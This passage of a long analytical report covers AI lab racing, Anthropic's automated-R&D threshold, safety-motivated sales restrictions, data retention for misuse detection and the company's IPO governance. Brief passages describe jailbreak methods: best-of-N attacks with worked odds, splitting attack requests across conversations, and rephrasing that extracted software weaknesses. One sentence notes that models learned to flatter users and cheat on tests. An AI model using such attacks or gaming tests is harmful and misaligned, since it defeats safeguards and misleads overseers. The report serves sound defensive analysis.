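Gan's results support part of Anthropic's argument. If one of the three labs alone slowed to the 0.06% level, the other two would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That drop is only about 27% of the reduction from a rule that bound everyone.

An 18-point reduction is still large, though, and is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning that a one-sided pause could make the world less safe. The model can't resolve that disagreement because its three labs are equally careful, so a pause doesn't put a careless lab ahead. If the prize were smaller, competitors would also respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up instead of slowing down.

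More labs generally make the race worse. In the main version of the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. Customers benefit from a choice of suppliers, as Copilot's users do, but each new competitor also gives the labs another rival to overtake. Gan finds one unusual solution, which is for every lab to publish its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

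### The assumptions behind the numbers

Gan's figures describe a scenario, and several of them are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, then chose a contest term that would make them do so. The term's large value is the amount of competition needed to explain that assumed behaviour, and nobody has measured it in the real market.

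If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, so the harm that labs impose on each other becomes the larger cause. If the risk is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed race. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, although Gan points out that those aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

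The most important assumption is that safety research makes delay useful. If the labs learned nothing about controlling their models in an extra month, the delay would only lengthen their exposure to the danger, and they would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. A pause therefore helps little unless the lab does useful safety work during it.

Gan also leaves out the money labs earn from customers before the takeoff ends. Labs in the model compete for future leadership, so it explains why they might race even without today's coding revenue. That revenue could speed up research by paying for chips, but serving customers could also slow it by using chips that research could otherwise use.

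### When Anthropic's research doubled its pace

Anthropic's policy has two versions of its threshold for automating AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years of normal progress in one year.

In the policy's example, improvements in computing and algorithms normally make training nine times as effective each year. Doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective in a year, because the gains from two normal years multiply. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the increase in pace and that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it either observes such a doubling or expects one.

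Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. This makes the threshold harder to reach, and the timing is a little uncomfortable because the company reached it soon afterward. But Anthropic explained the change in its changelog, and the reason makes sense for a rule meant to detect accelerating progress.

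METR then spent eleven weeks between August and October studying Anthropic's research from the inside. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

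The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

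Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety concern, but a company protecting trade secrets from competitors would give the same reason.

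Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The cancellation doesn't show that the split was bad, but the result would have been among the best available evidence on whether revenue growth crowds out safety research.

METR's findings still deserve a fair amount of trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. It has also criticised Anthropic before, writing in May that the analysis of these risks in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026).

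### Crossing the threshold without stopping

In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than double. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed as of July. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence suggested that it had, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

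Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November that it had. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In a system card dated 9 November, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not itself met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

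Acting on a forecast is sensible, because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. Anthropic had admitted on 2 November that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But the public can't examine the forecast, because the filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this point:

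- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to report them
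- publish its progress, subject to review by at least one outside expert

These are serious measures, but Anthropic treats many of them as goals. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry at the same threshold. A lab should be able to argue strongly that even a government-backed team couldn't steal and misuse its models, that its own chief executive couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard before continuing.

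The old policy also set a threshold for dramatic acceleration and required safeguards at that threshold. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to finish them or stop. The new policy requires a delay only if Anthropic clearly leads its competitors or has strong evidence that they have all contained the risk. OpenAI is so close that Anthropic probably doesn't meet the first condition, and Anthropic has not said that it meets the second.

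The policy rewrite made a practical difference within nine months. Anthropic can keep developing models, and keep paying for roughly $900 billion of promised computing, while it is still "evaluating the implications" of the threshold. This doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy for that purpose, but a critic in February could have predicted which promise would matter first.

### Limits that would apply to every lab

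If competition is the problem, the obvious remedy is a limit that covers all the labs, which Anthropic says it wants. Mowshowitz takes its prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will slow AI progress only as part of an industry-wide effort.

The labs have agreed on safety checks but not on speed. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

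Gan estimates that without a speed limit, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54% if every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety research instead of 5%. The labs would use part of the added safety to race faster. If they also followed a common speed limit, the probability would fall to about 4%. The model doesn't measure how well the accord's audits work, so these estimates don't show that audits are useless, but they are a reason to want more than audits.

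On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

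OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested tracking progress by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it is a single number and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, which labs can train for.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This is a strong objection, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at repairing code without making it better at predicting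 text, so a lab could obey the limit and still pull ahead. Models have also learned to flatter users and cheat on tests through this kind of training.

Any agreement also needs a way to catch cheating. Equal limits leave the labs' relative positions unchanged, but a lab that secretly broke them would gain an advantage. Inspectors would need to see how fast each lab was actually progressing, and Anthropic redacted that kind of evidence from METR's report. METR saw it privately, so confidential inspection is possible, but the other labs would have to trust an inspector who couldn't show them the evidence.

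Antitrust law is another obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors because they often leave customers with higher prices or worse products, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like one of these. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued four labs, alleging that the labs' leaders had formed an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing down, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). These customers went to court to oppose a slowdown, though a few plaintiffs may not represent many subscribers.

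Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most responding antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Existing law may allow labs to make some safety agreements. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that qualifying joint research and standard-setting are judged by the "rule of reason", which means a court weighs their benefits against the damage to competition. Gan argues that safety standards and limits on the pace of research could be treated differently from agreements on prices, though his model doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless. A law that imposed the same limit on every lab would remove the need for a private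 agreement and would also bind labs that refused to sign one.

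## Sales refused or limited on safety grounds

Unless a limit binds every lab, a lab that holds back a model or turns away a customer bears the cost alone, and its competitors can take the business. Anthropic accepted such a cost at least four times between September 2025 and June 2026. It stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, refused to drop two limits on military and surveillance use, restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and told businesses that it would keep records of what they did with Claude Fable.

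A lab might refuse a sale because it is concerned about safety, but it may also be short of chips, want attention, fear legal trouble or hope to win more cautious customers.

### Claude Mythos Preview, for a few customers

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of users because it was worried about misuse, particularly hacking. Through its Project Glasswing programme, selected companies could use Anthropic's most capable models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. One of them was FIS, which runs payment systems for banks. The idea was to let defenders repair their software before criminals had a similar tool.

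Two months later Anthropic eased the restriction, but only for a version with added safeguards against hacking and biological weapons. This version, Claude Fable 5, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 and was released to businesses and paying subscribers. It passes high-risk prompts to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Traders Union's *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5*.

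Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the lost sales. At the generous rate used earlier for a delayed model, the two months cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion, or roughly 15% of its second-quarter revenue. Revenue more than doubled that quarter despite the restriction.

The real loss may have been much smaller, because Anthropic was short of computing power. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that customer demand had strained Anthropic's computing supply and that it rented a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's operations. A lab loses little by holding back a model it couldn't have run for everyone. The wider release came soon after Anthropic had found more capacity.

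Anthropic sold Fable 5 widely but not Mythos 5. The main difference between them is the safeguards, which suggests that concern about misuse decided who could buy each one. A shortage of chips doesn't explain the decision, because the two share a model and should need about the same computing power for the same work.

The restriction was also good advertising. A lab that calls its model too dangerous for general sale is telling buyers how capable the model is, and the companies it invites to try the model may become large customers. Mythos Preview is therefore fairly good evidence that safety affected the release, but weak evidence of how much money Anthropic would give up for safety.

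### When the government took Fable off sale

On 12 June, days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" both models for every customer to comply, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

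*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers prompted the order. They reportedly found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal software weaknesses, and told the White House. Anthropic called the problem minor and said that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code.

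These lost sales don't count as a sacrifice, because Anthropic sent senior staff to Washington to argue against the order. The order also makes it harder to tell why a lab restricts a dangerous model after June 2026. The lab may be acting on principle, or it may be trying to keep the government from switching the model off. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

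### Why Anthropic wanted to keep records

Many businesses buy Claude on "zero data retention" terms, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. On 9 June Anthropic made an exception for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The change didn't affect consumers, because Anthropic already kept their data for safety purposes.

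Anthropic's reason was that some attacks don't show up in a single request. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one of 300 versions succeeds is

*1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%*

Anthropic can easily see the pattern in the 300 attempts if it keeps the requests for a month, but it can't connect them if it checks each request separately and then deletes it.

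Attackers can also split a job across conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question on its own could come from an honest IT worker. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions.

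### Why a bank or law firm wants nothing kept

A bank that trusts Anthropic completely can still object to these records, because thieves can steal anything on a server and a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court in the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including those users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its zero-retention customers because it had never had their data. A promise not to train on their data would not have protected these customers from the order.

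Law firms hold privileged material, which the other side in a lawsuit normally can't demand to see, and banks hold information that could move share prices. Strict rules govern who may read either. Under the June terms, a small group of approved Anthropic staff could read conversations that the company's software had flagged for potential serious harm, and Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years. Anthropic logged every access and prevented reviewers from copying the data, but people outside the law firm or bank could still read it.

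Paperwork was another obstacle. Companies told Anthropic that when they add a supplier that stores their data, they have to notify all their customers and update contracts. For a large bank, that could be a lot of work just to use one model.

In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its rule requiring data logs would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across many requests while keeping its zero-retention terms. The system would send OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the prompts or answers that triggered it.

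According to the DeepLearning.AI article, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. No figure for the lost revenue is public. The loss was probably well below the total revenue from these customers, since they could still buy Anthropic's other models on the old terms.

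### How customers got the rule changed

On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Automated systems scan a rolling window of those records for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen login details.
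3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they send a warning to the customer's security staff, who investigate it.
4. No one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

The service opened to eligible customers as a public beta in November. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's systems.

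Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Kate Jensen, its head of Americas, said the company had spent hundreds of hours with customers on an alternative, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Reuters reported on 20 August, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic had been working on the change for months. If so, OpenAI's announcement the day before didn't cause the change, though it may have affected the timing.

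The compromise keeps the ability to look for patterns over time, which Anthropic had called essential, but drops review by someone outside the customer's company. That review could matter if the customer is misusing the model. For example, if the owner of a small investment firm used Claude to plan a fraud, a warning could have reached a reviewer at Anthropic under the June terms. Under the new terms, it would go to the owner's own company, and the announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic would also learn of it.

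The interim arrangement was a bigger concession, because it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. About three weeks after describing the records as essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, Anthropic agreed to do without them for some of its most valuable customers. It may have judged that large regulated companies were unlikely to launch attacks, but it had also warned that criminals steal such companies' login details and that this is hard to detect without monitoring.

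In both companies' designs, software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, so a promise that employees can't see the conversation is weaker than a promise that nobody can. As of August, neither company had explained how its software would read the data safely or published an independent audit of its design.

The June rule is still good evidence that Anthropic will risk sales for a safeguard, because the company predicted the loss in writing and imposed the rule anyway. The rule drove away cautious buyers and was poor publicity, so a wish to attract those buyers can't explain it. Anthropic may have acted partly out of self-interest, since the same records could reveal competitors copying the model through huge numbers of requests. Its retreat is equally good evidence that large customers can get a safeguard changed within three months.

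### Two limits on military use

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control such weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

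In February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

Pentagon officials saw the refusal as a supplier interfering with the military's work. One of them, Emil Michael, said "there is no AI company more hostile to the warfighter", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. The objection has some merit, because voters can't remove a software supplier as they can a government. But a company has an ordinary reason not to sell its product for a use it doubts is safe, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere.

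Anthropic chose to risk the contract. The government's response caused the rest of the loss, but the Pentagon had threatened the designation before Anthropic's final refusal, so the company knew it might lose more than one customer. The contract's full value was less than 5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and the payments would have been spread over more than one year. The designation could cost far more. According to Anintent, a website summarising a Fortune report, the court case could put billions in revenue at risk. A secondhand summary is weak evidence for such a large figure, but companies that work for the Pentagon do have reason to avoid a supplier it has blacklisted.

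Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The overall figures show no such damage so far. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled between February and the end of May, though it might have risen faster without the dispute.

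Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court. In August a district court largely sided with the company and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning should worry any lab that wants to limit how a government uses its models, because enforcing a limit requires some influence over the model. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

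Anthropic has kept both limits. Of the four decisions, this one is the hardest to explain as good business. A chip shortage probably doesn't explain it, because one contract of this size would have used little of Anthropic's capacity. Publicity is a more plausible motive, since the refusal suited Anthropic's reputation and may have pleased its staff and some private customers. But a company interested only in publicity would probably have looked for a compromise once the government started cutting off its sales.

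### Comparable decisions at Google and OpenAI

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It then published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

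Google told Bloomberg that it couldn't be sure the Pentagon's JEDI contract would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have, so it might have lost even if it had bid. The contract was worth $10 billion over a decade. If Google had a one-in-ten chance of winning, not bidding reduced its expected revenue by $1 billion over that period. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021.

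In February 2025 Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making them. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Pressure from employees seems to have contributed to the original pledges at least as much as the leaders' convictions did, which is a reason to expect such limits to weaken when staff have less influence.

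OpenAI's closest parallel to Mythos Preview is Voice Engine, a model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. In March 2024 OpenAI gave it to a small group of partners and held off on a wide release, citing the potential for misuse. Voice Engine would probably have earned much less than a leading coding model. OpenAI gave up more, at least in time, when it paused some training after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic said in August that it saw no current need for a similar pause, according to Axios, so it hasn't always been the more cautious of the two companies.

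### The bar on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it doesn't offer its models. A Singapore software company with a Chinese parent, for example, could no longer buy Claude.

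Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so the models could end up serving China's military. Customers could also use Claude to build competing models through *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of its 2025 revenue. Growth soon made up for the loss, since Anthropic earned more than twice as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. There is no sign that Anthropic has eased the rule.

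National loyalty is a good explanation for the bar, though it would have favoured saying yes to the Pentagon. Amodei cited the bar during the Pentagon dispute as evidence that Anthropic had put American interests ahead of its own revenue. Commercial self-defence also explains a good deal, since Chinese labs sell cheaper models and Anthropic has accused some of them of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". Axios reports that Anthropic's critics consider distillation a normal part of AI development and find the complaint odd from a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

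Anthropic gave up revenue by barring these customers, but the ban also protected it from competitors. The ban is therefore weaker evidence than the Pentagon refusal that the company would give up revenue purely to prevent harm to others. It also works only if Anthropic can tell who its customers are and what they are doing.

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whose use broke its policies or terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue, several times what it expected to lose by cutting off Chinese-owned companies.

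The filing doesn't name these customers. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts think much of the money came from distillation. If they are right, some of these customers may be the kind of company the 2025 rule was meant to exclude, using accounts that hide their identity. Fraud and hacking also break the rules, and the total doesn't separate them from less dangerous violations.

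The sum is what customers who broke the rules paid before Anthropic limited or closed their accounts, so it depends on how quickly Anthropic acts as well as on how many customers break the rules. An account that spends $100,000 a day adds $2 million to the total if Anthropic takes 20 days to close it, but $200,000 if it takes two. Anthropic could therefore lower the total by acting faster, even if just as many people tried to abuse its models.

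In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic says that finding violations can take time and that banned users may return with new accounts. It calls the delay common across the industry, but the article gives no typical time between a violation and the account's closure. Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September, when at least seven of the nine months had passed, and it expects the share to shrink. But better monitoring may uncover violations it had missed, which would raise the estimate.

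Stopping all rule-breaking use would look expensive at first. If rule-breaking customers accounted for the same share of revenue throughout the year, they paid Anthropic $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion in the second quarter, when its operating profit was just under $1 billion. The same share of third-quarter revenue would be $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. Anthropic told investors that enforcement could reduce its revenue and growth and make its results less predictable.

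The real cost is probably much lower, because Anthropic also has to pay to run the model for these customers. With fewer rule-breakers, it could have rented less of the expensive short-term computing capacity it uses, or sold more of it to honest customers. If a customer is using Claude to train a cheaper competitor, closing the account also protects Anthropic's future sales.

Enforcement is a better test of Anthropic's priorities when a violation harms strangers rather than Anthropic, because a fraudster who pays on time and never copies the model is financially a good customer. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety, which would be understandable in a document written to sell shares. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic acts as quickly against fraudsters as against competitors if it broke down the 5% to 7% by type of violation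 and published how long it took to close each kind of account.

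## Anthropic's share offering and the warnings of its staff

Anthropic made all four of those decisions as a private company. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and many of the new owners will care more about the share price than about the reasons for delaying a model. Anthropic prepared for this by separating ownership from control, so the people who put up most of the money choose few or none of the directors. How well that protects a costly safety decision depends on who does choose the directors and what those people want.

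### From the filing to the first trade

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and amended it three times. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 17 November, lists a planned offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic set the price at $83 and increased the offering to 980 million shares. Trading began on 19 November and the sale closed on 20 November. The banks running the offering used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised Anthropic's own proceeds from the public sale to $91.6 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026).

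Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that they would have almost no say in the company and that its products might endanger humanity. Neither warning seems to have put many of them off, since they bought more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell a day earlier, at a price above the top of its range.

The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Investors who lose patience can sell their shares even if they can't vote, and a lower share price would reduce the amount Anthropic raises in its next share sale. This pressure is weak for now because the offering left Anthropic with plenty of cash.

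Suppliers have other ways to pressure Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes contracts that govern when the company can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Google, for instance, has promised up to $10 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Zinner adds that these contracts don't show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

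### A duty to balance, without fixed weights

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must also consider the interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects, which would include the hospital in the earlier examples.

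The directors of an ordinary company can delay a dangerous product, but they have to justify the delay as good for shareholders in the long run, for example by arguing that a scandal would cost more than the lost sales. Anthropic's directors can also justify a delay on the grounds that it protects the public, even if shareholders never recover the lost sales. Anthropic gives the decision whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of where this freedom matters.

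The same freedom allows directors to release the model. Suppose a release would earn $800 million and expose outsiders to $1 billion of expected harm. Directors could hold the model back or decide that its benefits to customers and to Anthropic's safety research justify the risk. The law requires them to balance these interests but doesn't specify how much a dollar of harm to an outsider should count. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly describes the prospectus as leaving the company "wiggle room" on its founding promise.

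Anthropic didn't think that being a public benefit corporation was enough for the problems it expected, so it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of the directors, who balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit.

### The trust and its four seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has no claim on Anthropic's profits, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. A trustee should therefore not personally lose money when a delay lowers the share price.

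Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. The trust has five places but only four trustees, listed in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who joined in October.

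The trustees are experienced and fairly independent, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In a dispute over a release, the trustees could tell whether executives had followed the agreed process, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether the model's safeguards were good enough.

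The trust's influence is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and can change the directors. The directors oversee the executives, who decide when to release a model. If the executives don't bring a problem to the board, the trustees may never hear of it, although the trust must get advance notice of a few major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

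The trust's majority on the board depends on it filling all four of its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May. As a result, the board on 7 October had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement, so the trust may not be able to fill all of them on its own.

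Outsiders have had trouble checking the rest of the rules. As of early October, the agreement that governs the trust was not public. Two weeks later, in a Wall Street Journal report, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described a trust that could block important decisions under undisclosed provisions. It is odd for Anthropic to ask the public to rely on the trust as a safeguard without publishing the agreement.

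### Five classes of share

Anthropic divides its shares into five classes, and only Class A was for sale to the public. The table shows what each one does.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
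| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The single Class F share keeps 50.1% of that vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Anthropic tells Class A buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares give them no general vote.

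Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic's trust is unusual. Class F alone would protect the founders from investors whether the founders wanted to be careful or reckless.

The founders also have a financial interest. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. People that rich may care much more about how Anthropic changes the world than about another billion dollars. But a founder who plans to give the money away may think a higher share price also does good.

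The founders vote Class F together. If a majority of them can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes went to a candidate who promised faster releases, Class F would also split 70 to 30, and investors would fill the seat. A serious quarrel among the founders would therefore give public shareholders control of up to three seats, though the trust would keep its four.

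Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after Class F disappears, so the choice of trustees matters more with each founder who leaves.

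### If directors delay a profitable model

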